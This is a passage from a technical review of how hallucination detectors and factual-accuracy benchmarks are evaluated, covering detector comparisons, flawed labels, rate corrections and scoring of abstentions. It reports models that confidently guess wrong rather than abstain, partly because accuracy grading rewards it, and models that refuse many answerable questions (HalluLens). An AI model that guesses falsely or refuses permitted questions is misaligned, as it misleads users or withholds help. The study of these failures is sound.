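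Probes transfer less well from short answers to long ones than from long to short. Probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but a developer who wants to monitor long answers will still need some long examples.

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. The rules limited detectors to 13 billion parameters and banned retrieval and web search, so a detector had to rely on what it had learned in training. The best AUROC was 0.772 on new questions, and 0.767 on new questions answered by models absent from the training data. Some test questions were chosen because they regularly caused hallucinations, so results might differ on ordinary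 questions.

### Comparing the methods on the same answers

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, questions and settings. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, giving every detector the same answers and labels. The main tests used four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the researchers excluded abstentions.

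The table gives average AUROCs over the four models, first for all the detectors at each level of access.

| Task | Text only | Token probabilities | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Responses based on supplied material (RAGTruth) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
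| Maths word problems | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Computer code | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

More access did not reliably improve average detection performance, but individual detectors differed widely. On TriviaQA, a probe called MIND averaged 0.88, while CCS, which also uses activations but learns mostly without labels, averaged 0.63.

The next table compares individual detectors. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability the model assigns to that verdict. SAPLMA and MIND are small neural networks trained on hidden states. The last column shows the time needed to check 100 answers from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, on one graphics processor. This time includes generating any extra answers the detector needs and any training, but not labelling the training data.

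| Detector | Access | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | XSum | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | Text | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 11 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment classifier | Text | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 441 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 4.5 |
| Self-evaluation | Probabilities | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 174 |
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 444 |
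| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 4.6 |
| MIND | Activations | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 84 |

#### Summaries

All these methods did poorly on news summaries. The best detector, a probe called PRISM, averaged an AUROC of only 0.66. Li and colleagues used the test answers to decide whether a high or a low score should count as a warning, and none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. A detector with no real ability would therefore tend to have an AUROC slightly above 0.5, so the 0.53 for semantic entropy and verbalised confidence is weak evidence that either works on summaries.

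An evaluator can check a summary against its source document, and these results are a good reason to do so whenever a document is available.

#### Open questions

Every detector in the table did worse on TruthfulQA than on trivia, the other set of open questions. On trivia, several methods ranked wrong answers above right ones more than 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy fell to 0.57, while the two trained probes stayed above 0.75. A model may have learned the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests and repeat them consistently, so this pattern would be expected if methods that look for disagreement miss repeated errors.

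But the probes had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the benchmark's own datasets, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy used no labels. TruthfulQA is also small. One model's test set had only 154 answers, and SelfCheckGPT's 95% confidence interval there ran from 0.57 to 0.76.

Semantic entropy may do better than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues used five samples per question, half as many as in the Canberra example, and a different entailment classifier from those used in some earlier versions of the method.

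The gap also appeared in a smaller test with a large model, Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy scored 0.70 on TriviaQA and 0.57 on TruthfulQA, while MIND scored 0.86 and 0.83.

#### Cost

Resampling spends most of its time generating the extra answers, which averaged 224 tokens in total per question. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy each took about 100 times as long as perplexity. The extra time did not always improve detection. On the four datasets in the timing test, which covered science questions, conversation, maths and code, perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.773 and SelfCheckGPT's entailment version averaged 0.770.

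If token probabilities are available, it makes sense to try perplexity first and use resampling only if it does better on a labelled sample of the answers that need checking. With access to activations and enough labelled answers, a probe is probably the better choice. When only the text is available, resampling is slow but usually more informative than asking the model how confident it is.

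## Testing a detector before trusting its numbers

A detector can do well in a published test but badly on the outputs someone wants to check if the test used a different kind of text or had faulty labels. Before relying on a hallucination rate, it is worth testing the detector on a labelled sample of those outputs and correcting the rate for the errors found.

### Scores that do not carry over

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people marked hallucinated spans. Its 6,461 examples cover six tasks: summarisation, translation, data-to-text generation, biographies, open questions and questions about a supplied document. Huang and Lane tested seven detectors on these examples and measured span F1, the F1 for individual tokens inside the marked spans.

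The table shows results for three of the detectors on the summaries. One is a Llama 2 model tuned on RAGTruth, and another is a small model tuned on PsiloQA, a set of machine-generated questions and answers. The third is GPT-5-mini with a prompt and no special training.

| Summaries from | Share of words hallucinated | Tuned on RAGTruth | Tuned on PsiloQA | Prompted GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
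| RAGTruth | 3.0% | 0.835 | 0.053 | 0.541 |
| FaithBench | 15.4% | 0.323 | 0.225 | 0.387 |
| The 2020 study of BBC articles | 46.6% | 0.357 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

Each tuned detector tended to flag about the same share of text as was labelled hallucinated in its training data. Hallucinations are rare in RAGTruth's summaries, so the detector tuned on RAGTruth flagged too little on other data. The detector tuned on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain a hallucination, flagged too much in RAGTruth.

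The scoring probably widens the gap. Huang and Lane average F1 over examples and appear to give a perfect score when a detector flags nothing in a clean response. A detector that rarely flags anything would therefore score well on RAGTruth's summaries.

The detector tuned on RAGTruth scored 0.865 on that dataset's question answering but 0.367 on open questions. GPT-5-mini's scores varied less, at 0.603 and 0.402. The tuned detector averaged higher over all six tasks (0.518 against 0.498), but three of those tasks include RAGTruth data. On the other three, it averaged 0.373 and GPT-5-mini averaged 0.454. A tuned detector is a good choice when the outputs closely resemble its training data. Otherwise, a prompted model such as GPT-5-mini is safer.

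Span scores also depend on how the test treats boundaries. Suppose an annotator marks "built in 1931" in the Harwick summary and a detector flags only "1931". The detector scores 0 if the spans must match exactly, 0.5 if the test counts words, and 1 if it counts sentences. Belikova and Rykov give a similar example in which one prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00. In their view, a score describes the benchmark as well as the detector.

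Belikova and Rykov also measured human performance on 154 answers to open questions, each marked by several annotators. They compared each annotator with the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.653 by character but only 0.288 when spans had to match exactly. GPT-5-mini scored 0.642 on this dataset in SHAM-Bench. The comparison is rough because the human and model scores were calculated differently, but the model may agree with the annotators about as well as the annotators agree with one another.

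Belikova and Rykov propose a more lenient score, Span Coverage F1, which counts any flag that lies entirely within a marked span as correct. However, flagging one character in every marked span gives a perfect score while covering about 3% of the marked text, so they recommend reporting the score with a measure of overlap.

### Labels that create false progress

Many tests of detectors use automatic labels. A program compares each answer with a short reference answer and labels the answer hallucinated if the two share too few words. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) examines a common version of this rule, which accepts an answer if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3.

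In one of their examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of its 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and ROUGE-L is 0.15. The rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. But if the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes", ROUGE-L is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes.

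The rule penalizes long answers, so a detector can appear accurate by measuring length. Janiak and colleagues compared the rule's labels with those from a GPT-4o-mini judge. The table gives AUROCs for answers by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to questions people had typed into Google.

| Detector | Word-overlap labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
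| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Counting tokens beat both real detectors when the labels were based on word overlap. Repeating the sentences in an answer adds no information, but four repetitions raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

Janiak and colleagues report that perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, but they divide the drop by the lower score. Relative to the original score, it fell by 31%. The problem was also much smaller for the other model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, where perplexity's average score over three datasets rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725.

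The researchers' evidence that the judge's labels are better comes from 200 answers that people checked. The judge had an F1 of 0.83 on these answers, compared with 0.57 for the word-overlap rule. But the researchers chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the check shows which method is more accurate when they disagree, not how accurate either is on ordinary answers.

Replacing word overlap with a judge is not enough if the judge applies the wrong standard. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness. They then gave judge models two kinds of prompt. One told the judges to count any detail not in the short reference answer as a hallucination, and the other told them to count only contradictions and false details.

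With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.02. With the second prompt, it wrongly flagged 40 correct answers and missed 17 hallucinations, and its kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.71. Two people who labelled a subset separately had a kappa of 0.81 with each other. A judge's general ability therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will interpret a loosely worded instruction, and the only way to find out is to compare its labels with a person's.

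Human labels can be wrong too. In SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini flagged no part of 2,524 of the 10,066 spans that people had marked. GPT-5.4 sorted these misses by cause and attributed 64% of them to labelling errors. Nobody checked its classifications, and GPT-5.4 may be biased towards agreeing with another OpenAI model, so the true share could be much lower.

### Shortcuts in the test data

Some test sets contain clues unrelated to truth. *HaluEval* (2023), a widely used benchmark, includes thousands of hallucinated answers that ChatGPT wrote on request. The paper acknowledges that their quality depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions.

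*Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the hallucinated answers in its question-answering section average 66 characters, while the correct ones average 14. Only 5% of the hallucinated answers are under 25 characters, compared with 90% of the correct ones. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more, regardless of content, would therefore catch 95% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 10% of the correct answers, for a balanced accuracy of 92.5%.

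Faujdar and Kadvani found another shortcut in the same section. Word overlap with the source passage reached an AUROC of 0.817, but the hallucinated answers tended to have more overlap, while a faithfulness check assumes they have less. They attribute this to ChatGPT writing wrong answers that stay close to the topic. Length may also contribute, since a one-word answer can share at most one word with the passage.

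Newer datasets have similar problems. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that in 15,443 pairs of answers about company filings, hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes how Namjoo and colleagues tested TruthfulQA. Their classifier used only the length, negation and hedging of the answers, not the questions, and separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the pairs with the strongest clues lowered this to 0.528.

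Length can be a real sign of error rather than an artefact. Janiak and colleagues found that the wrong answers their models produced naturally also tended to be longer. When they gave Mistral five examples of short answers to follow, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.693 with judge labels, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. A detector that needs much more compute than counting words should at least perform clearly better than length alone.

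A test set with too many hallucinations can also make a poor detector look good. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of metric on four datasets, using output from 37 language models in part of the study. On two sets of dialogue, two of the metrics labelled every response hallucinated. Because most responses in those sets were hallucinated, these metrics were often right and appeared to agree with much better ones, which the paper calls a "mirage".

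If 80 of 100 responses are hallucinated, a detector that flags all 100 has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Flagging nearly everything can also inflate F1 on balanced data. On HaluEval's summaries, Faujdar and Kadvani found that BERTScore had the highest F1 of five methods (0.658) because it flagged nearly everything, but its AUROC was 0.469, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance.

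Kulkarni and colleagues also found that results on one dataset poorly predicted results on another. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one dialogue set and 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues, slightly worse than guessing. A GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with people most consistently, averaging 0.74.

### A test on one's own outputs

These problems suggest the following procedure.

1. Write down what counts as a hallucination, what the unit is and how to treat abstentions, before looking at any of the detector's results.
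2. Draw a random sample of the outputs to be measured, and have people label them without seeing the detector's flags.
3. Split the sample in two. Use the first part to choose the detector's cut-off and any prompt wording, then leave both unchanged.
4. Run the detector on the second part. Also try flagging everything, flagging nothing and flagging the longest outputs.
5. Report sensitivity and specificity for each task and type of error, with the number of labels behind each figure.

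Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of hallucination-free outputs that it does not flag.

The sample should be random because a set of hard cases, like FaithBench, would give misleading error rates.

Step 3 matters because a cut-off chosen on the test answers will fit peculiarities of those answers. When Valjakka and colleagues chose a ROUGE-L cut-off this way for Llama's answers, kappa was 0.403. It fell to 0.353 when they chose the cut-off on other answers. Faujdar and Kadvani used 1,000 examples to choose each cut-off and another 2,000 to test it. They picked the cut-off with the highest value of sensitivity + specificity − 1, which gives the two equal weight. Someone with time to review many warnings might accept a lower specificity to catch more errors.

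A detector's overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness on one type of error. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared a detector of numerical errors with human labels on 50 samples. The detector missed 1.1% of the overt hallucinations but 46.6% of a subtler type, in which the model states an amount such as "3.3 billion" without support. It would be fine for catching overt hallucinations, but if it found few unsupported amounts, that would be weak evidence that the text contained few.

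A detector's performance depends on the task as much as on the type of error. Li and colleagues found that it varied with both the task and the model that wrote the answers, so results from testing a detector on one model's summaries may not apply to another model's.

### Correcting the measured rate

The share of outputs that a detector flags is not the hallucination rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the hallucinations the detector missed:

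measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for judge models:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of outputs. The estimated true hallucination rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%.

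Of 1,000 outputs with a true hallucination rate of 4%, 40 are hallucinated, and the detector catches 32 of them. It also flags 5% of the 960 sound outputs, or 48. It flags 80 outputs in total, or 8%, and most of those flags are false alarms.

If the same detector flags 5% of outputs, the estimated hallucination rate is zero, because it would flag 5% even if none contained a hallucination. The next table shows the average percentage it would flag at other true rates.

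| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 4% | 8% |
| 8% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

The measured rate is too high when hallucinations are rare and too low when they are common. Differences between models also look smaller than they are. A model that hallucinates 8% of the time appears only slightly worse than one that hallucinates 4% of the time.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction for a judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. With those values, the correction lowers a measured rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a rate of 20% almost unchanged.

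When the hallucination rate is low, the estimate of the true rate depends heavily on the detector's specificity. A measured rate of 8% would imply a true rate of 1.4% if specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, and 6.5% if it were 0.97. Measuring specificity to within two percentage points takes about 460 labelled sound outputs, and many tests have far fewer.

Correcting a hallucination rate using too few labels can produce an impossible result. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommended items that were not in a catalogue. For films, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.

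*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate is negative whenever the measured rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. This can happen by chance when the true rate is close to zero, or because specificity was poorly estimated. Reporting the range of plausible rates is better than rounding the estimate up to zero and concluding that the model doesn't hallucinate.

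The correction also assumes that the detector makes each kind of mistake equally often on the labelled sample and on the outputs being measured. In the recommender study, the judge's error rate was 2.3% for films and 21.8% for Amazon products, so one correction for both would have been wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient sample can distort the result. To compare two models, an evaluator should estimate the detector's error rates separately for each.

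Sensitivity must also be measured in the same unit as the rate it corrects, so a sensitivity measured on whole responses can't correct a rate per claim. *Catching One in Five* (2026) had this problem with a judge of customer-service conversations. It had measured the share of error patterns that the judge found, but the formula needed the share of individual replies. The paper also warns that a rate near zero from a judge with low sensitivity gives very little information. If a judge catches only a fifth of hallucinations and never raises a false alarm, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 5%.

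### Sampling margins

Even perfect labels leave some uncertainty, because another random sample would contain a different number of hallucinations. If people label n outputs and find a rate of p, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 5% measured on 1,000 outputs, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 3.6% to 6.4%. With 100 outputs, the margin is 4.3 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many outputs.

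This formula assumes that the outputs are independent, but a thousand claims from 50 biographies are not, because a model with little information about someone will probably get several claims about that person wrong. The margin should then reflect the variation between biographies, which will usually make it wider.

A corrected rate has a wider margin still, since the detector's sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends publishing a confidence interval with the corrected figure. If m is the measured rate and t the corrected one, an approximate margin is

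1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/n₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/n₁) / (se + sp − 1)

Here se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of outputs the detector checked, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of outputs people labelled sound and hallucinated. Suppose the detector flags 8% of 1,000 outputs, and its error rates are estimated from a separate random sample of 600, with 576 sound and 24 hallucinated. The corrected rate is 4%, plus or minus 3.3 percentage points.

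If those 600 outputs came from the same model and task, the human labels alone would give a more precise estimate. The rate in those labels is 4%, with a margin of 1.6 percentage points, about half that of the detector-based estimate.

The detector is more useful for deciding which outputs people should label. Reviewers could check all 80 flagged outputs and a random 300 of the 920 unflagged ones. If they found 32 hallucinations among the flagged outputs and 3 in the unflagged sample, the estimated rate would be (32 + 920 × 3/300) / 1,000, or 4.1%. The margin of error would be roughly 1.5 points, and reviewers would need to label 380 outputs instead of 600. The correction formula makes more sense for later batches that nobody has time to label, as long as the model and the task stay the same.

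## Scoring short answers, wrong guesses and refusals

Many benchmarks use questions with one short right answer, such as who relieved General MacArthur of his command in April 1951. A judge model compares each response with a reference answer and usually gives one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted. This is much simpler than checking a biography claim by claim. But the evaluator still has to decide how to score questions a model did not attempt, and that decision can reverse the ranking of two models.

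### Three denominators

Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 57 correctly and 37 wrongly, and abstains on the other 6. It has three hallucination rates.

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37 / 100 | 37% | How often someone who asks a question gets a wrong answer |
| Attempted answers | 37 / (57 + 37) | 39% | How often an answer is wrong |
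| Questions not answered correctly | 37 / (37 + 6) | 86% | How often the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it can't give the right answer |

Three denominators are in use for the rate of wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) divides by all questions. *HalluLens* divides by attempted answers in its test of short questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, divides by the questions not answered correctly, including any answered partly correctly.

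The next table adds two more invented models, one that knows a lot and never abstains, and one that knows little and usually does.

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Rate, all questions | Rate, attempted | Rate, not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 37 | 6 | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 81 | 9% | 47% | 10% |

The knowledgeable model has the lowest rate by the first two measures and the highest by the third. The third measure is useful for studying whether a model abstains when it should, but it is a poor guide to how many errors a user will see.

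The rate can also get worse when a model improves. If the first model correctly answered one of the six questions it had declined, it would make no new mistakes, but its rate would rise from 86% to 88% because the denominator would shrink from 43 to 42.

### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions written to be hard for the models of the time. In one, the model must give the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. SimpleQA reports the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted answers that are correct. Subtracting the second figure from 100% gives the hallucination rate among attempted answers.

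SimpleQA also combines the two figures in an F-score, their harmonic mean. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, this simplifies to 2C / (N + A). The first invented model would score 114/194, or 0.59.

This score penalizes wrong answers only mildly. As with F1 at K, an extra guess raises the score, on average, if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For this model the threshold is 29%, so it could improve its F-score with guesses that are wrong two times out of three.

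In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions selected from SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates and questions with unreliable reference answers, and balanced the topics. These changes make the reference answers more trustworthy, but the main score is still the F-score, so the incentive to guess is the same.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many developers report only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, which gives no credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading helps explain why hallucinations persist.

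If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model whose best answer has probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Even a model that picks a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, more than it would get for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the paper, compares this to a multiple-choice exam where a blank is sure to score zero but a wild guess might be right.

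If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses when unsure will score higher on accuracy than one that answers "I don't know." Developers who use accuracy to choose between versions of a model will therefore tend to keep the version that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and software. Nine grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model to rate responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

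On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained much more and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When Kalai and colleagues told both models how the test would score wrong answers and abstentions, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining more often rather than from having less knowledge.

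The other half of their argument explains why there will always be facts that a model can only guess. Early training teaches it to imitate text, and some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern it could learn. In a simplified setting, they prove that the error rate after this stage should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. Later training can reduce these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but abstentions then count against it in accuracy scores.

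### Making wrong answers cost points

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). If the model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the break-even point has to equal t. Setting t = L / (1 + L) and solving for L gives

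L = t / (1 − t)

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 75% sure breaks even, because 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. At 80% it gains 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but this is a misprint.)

The table scores the first invented model and a more cautious one that gets 50 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 45.

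| Confidence threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 57 right, 37 wrong | 50 right, 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 57 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −54 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −276 | 5 |

The cautious model scores lower on accuracy and higher at every other threshold in the table. Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. With t = 0.75, an abstention would earn 0.75 points and a wrong answer nothing, so the model should again answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

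Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. For AI benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, so that the model can be as cautious as the penalty warrants. They also propose adding penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests have little influence when most other benchmarks reward guessing.

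#### A test of the proposal

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. Each model answered a question twice, gave the first answer if it judged that the two agreed, and otherwise abstained. With ordinary prompts, this reduced errors for all four models but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

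The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each prompt, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The version that answered twice now scored higher for every model at every penalty. But at a penalty of zero, it picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Its higher score there shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but tells us little about the value of abstaining.

Without the extra step, the four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. At those penalties, each would have scored higher by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error therefore isn't enough if it overestimates its chance of being right.

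### Objections to the remedy

Any particular penalty for a wrong answer is somewhat arbitrary because the harm varies. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues agree that no single penalty fits every use, but they argue that a stated threshold is at least fair, because every model faces the same rule, and that testing several thresholds shows whether a model can adjust. This is a good argument for stating thresholds in benchmarks, but most users never state one. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't, so evaluators should also test ordinary prompts.

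Models may still hallucinate even as they gain knowledge and access to search. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will remain unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. Right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

Three grades are also crude, because a response can be partly right, hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues concede this, but defend their scheme as a practical improvement on two grades. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids choosing a threshold by training models to state a confidence with each answer and adding a Brier score penalty to the usual reward for being right. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence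 but only 0.04 at 20%. On average, a model scores best by stating its true chance of being right.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that models hallucinate because developers chase accuracy scores. The mathematics proves that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, and the experiment shows that it can make a useful fix look bad. Neither measures how much of the hallucination in released models comes from developers chasing accuracy. GPT-5-mini is evidence that a developer will sometimes release a model that abstains, even when this lowers a well-known score.

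### HalluLens

*HalluLens*, published in April 2025, reports refusals and wrong answers separately. The 13 models it tested are now old. Its three new tasks measure hallucination against the models' training data, using Wikipedia as a proxy for that data.

#### How it generates questions

A fixed set of questions can leak into the training data of later models, which may then memorise the answers. *HalluLens* therefore generates new questions for each evaluation, including for its short-answer task, PreciseWikiQA.

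1. Sort about 45,000 good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty, according to how well connected each page is to others. Poorly connected pages are harder because their contents probably appear less often in training data.
2. Pick 500 pages from each level and one random section from each page.
3. Have a language model write a question that the section fully answers.
4. In a separate step, have it answer the question from the section. Discard the question if the section doesn't contain the answer or if the answer is longer than ten words.

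This produces 5,000 questions. In a checked sample, 97.2% of the reference answers were correct. Changing the questions could make scores unstable, but the standard deviation over three runs averaged about one percentage point or less.

A Llama 3.1 70B judge then checks whether each response is a refusal and, if not, whether it is correct. Its accuracy was about 97% on refusals and 96% on correctness. Answers it cannot verify count as hallucinations.

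LongWiki, the second task, has 250 prompts that need an answer of at least a paragraph, such as describing the effects of a cyclone on the island of Réunion. It leaves out the hardest Wikipedia pages because models might refuse too many prompts about them for the results to be useful. It checks each claim in an answer against Wikipedia and reports precision and F1 at 32.

The third test, NonExistentRefusal, checks whether models describe things that don't exist. One part has 8,000 names made by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica". The other has 1,950 names of businesses, events and products. Three language models took turns inventing and combining these names, and the researchers searched the web to confirm that nothing by that name existed. A response fails if it treats the thing as real.

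#### What it found

The first three result columns come from PreciseWikiQA. The last averages the two kinds of made-up name.

| Model | Refused | Wrong, of attempts | Right, of all questions | LongWiki precision | Made-up names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 9% | 45% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 37% | 30% | 54% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 57% | 7% |
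| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 50% | 40% | 52% | 41% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% | 57% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 71% | 42% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 76% | 24% | 38% | 83% |

Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, 27%, but it refused 57% of all questions. GPT-4o refused 4% and was wrong in 45% of its attempts. Of all questions, Llama answered 32% correctly and 12% incorrectly, while GPT-4o answered 53% correctly and 43% incorrectly. If a right answer earns one point, GPT-4o scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below about two thirds of a point. Llama scores higher with larger penalties. For example, with a penalty of one point, it would score 20 per 100 questions and GPT-4o about 9.

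When a developer makes a model more willing to answer, its accuracy can rise even as it adds more wrong answers than right ones. This happened with the two 70B Llama models. Version 3.3 attempted 32 more questions in every 100 than version 3.1. Accuracy rose from 30% to 40%, but the model also gave about 22 more wrong answers per 100 questions. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the score would have fallen from 12 to about zero.

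A model that refuses often may still attempt many questions it gets wrong. Claude 3 Sonnet refused as many questions as Llama 3.1 405B but was wrong in 56% of its attempts, twice Llama's rate.

*HalluLens* calls every refusal in PreciseWikiQA a "false refusal" because the answer should be in the training data. That seems too harsh, since models don't learn everything they are trained on. Llama 3.1 8B got nearly half of the questions it attempted wrong, so it was probably right to refuse many of the others.

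The test of made-up names has the opposite bias, since a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Gemma models declined all questions about medicines, real or not, so their low failure rate there doesn't show whether they recognised the fakes. The two tasks are more informative together. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few made-up names, but it also refused most questions about real things.

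Nearly all the models did worse with mixed scientific names than with invented businesses and products. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the invented businesses and products. Claude models often failed more mildly, admitting uncertainty while still describing a plant that doesn't exist, but the test counted this the same as a confident description.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Models answer each question once, without tools.

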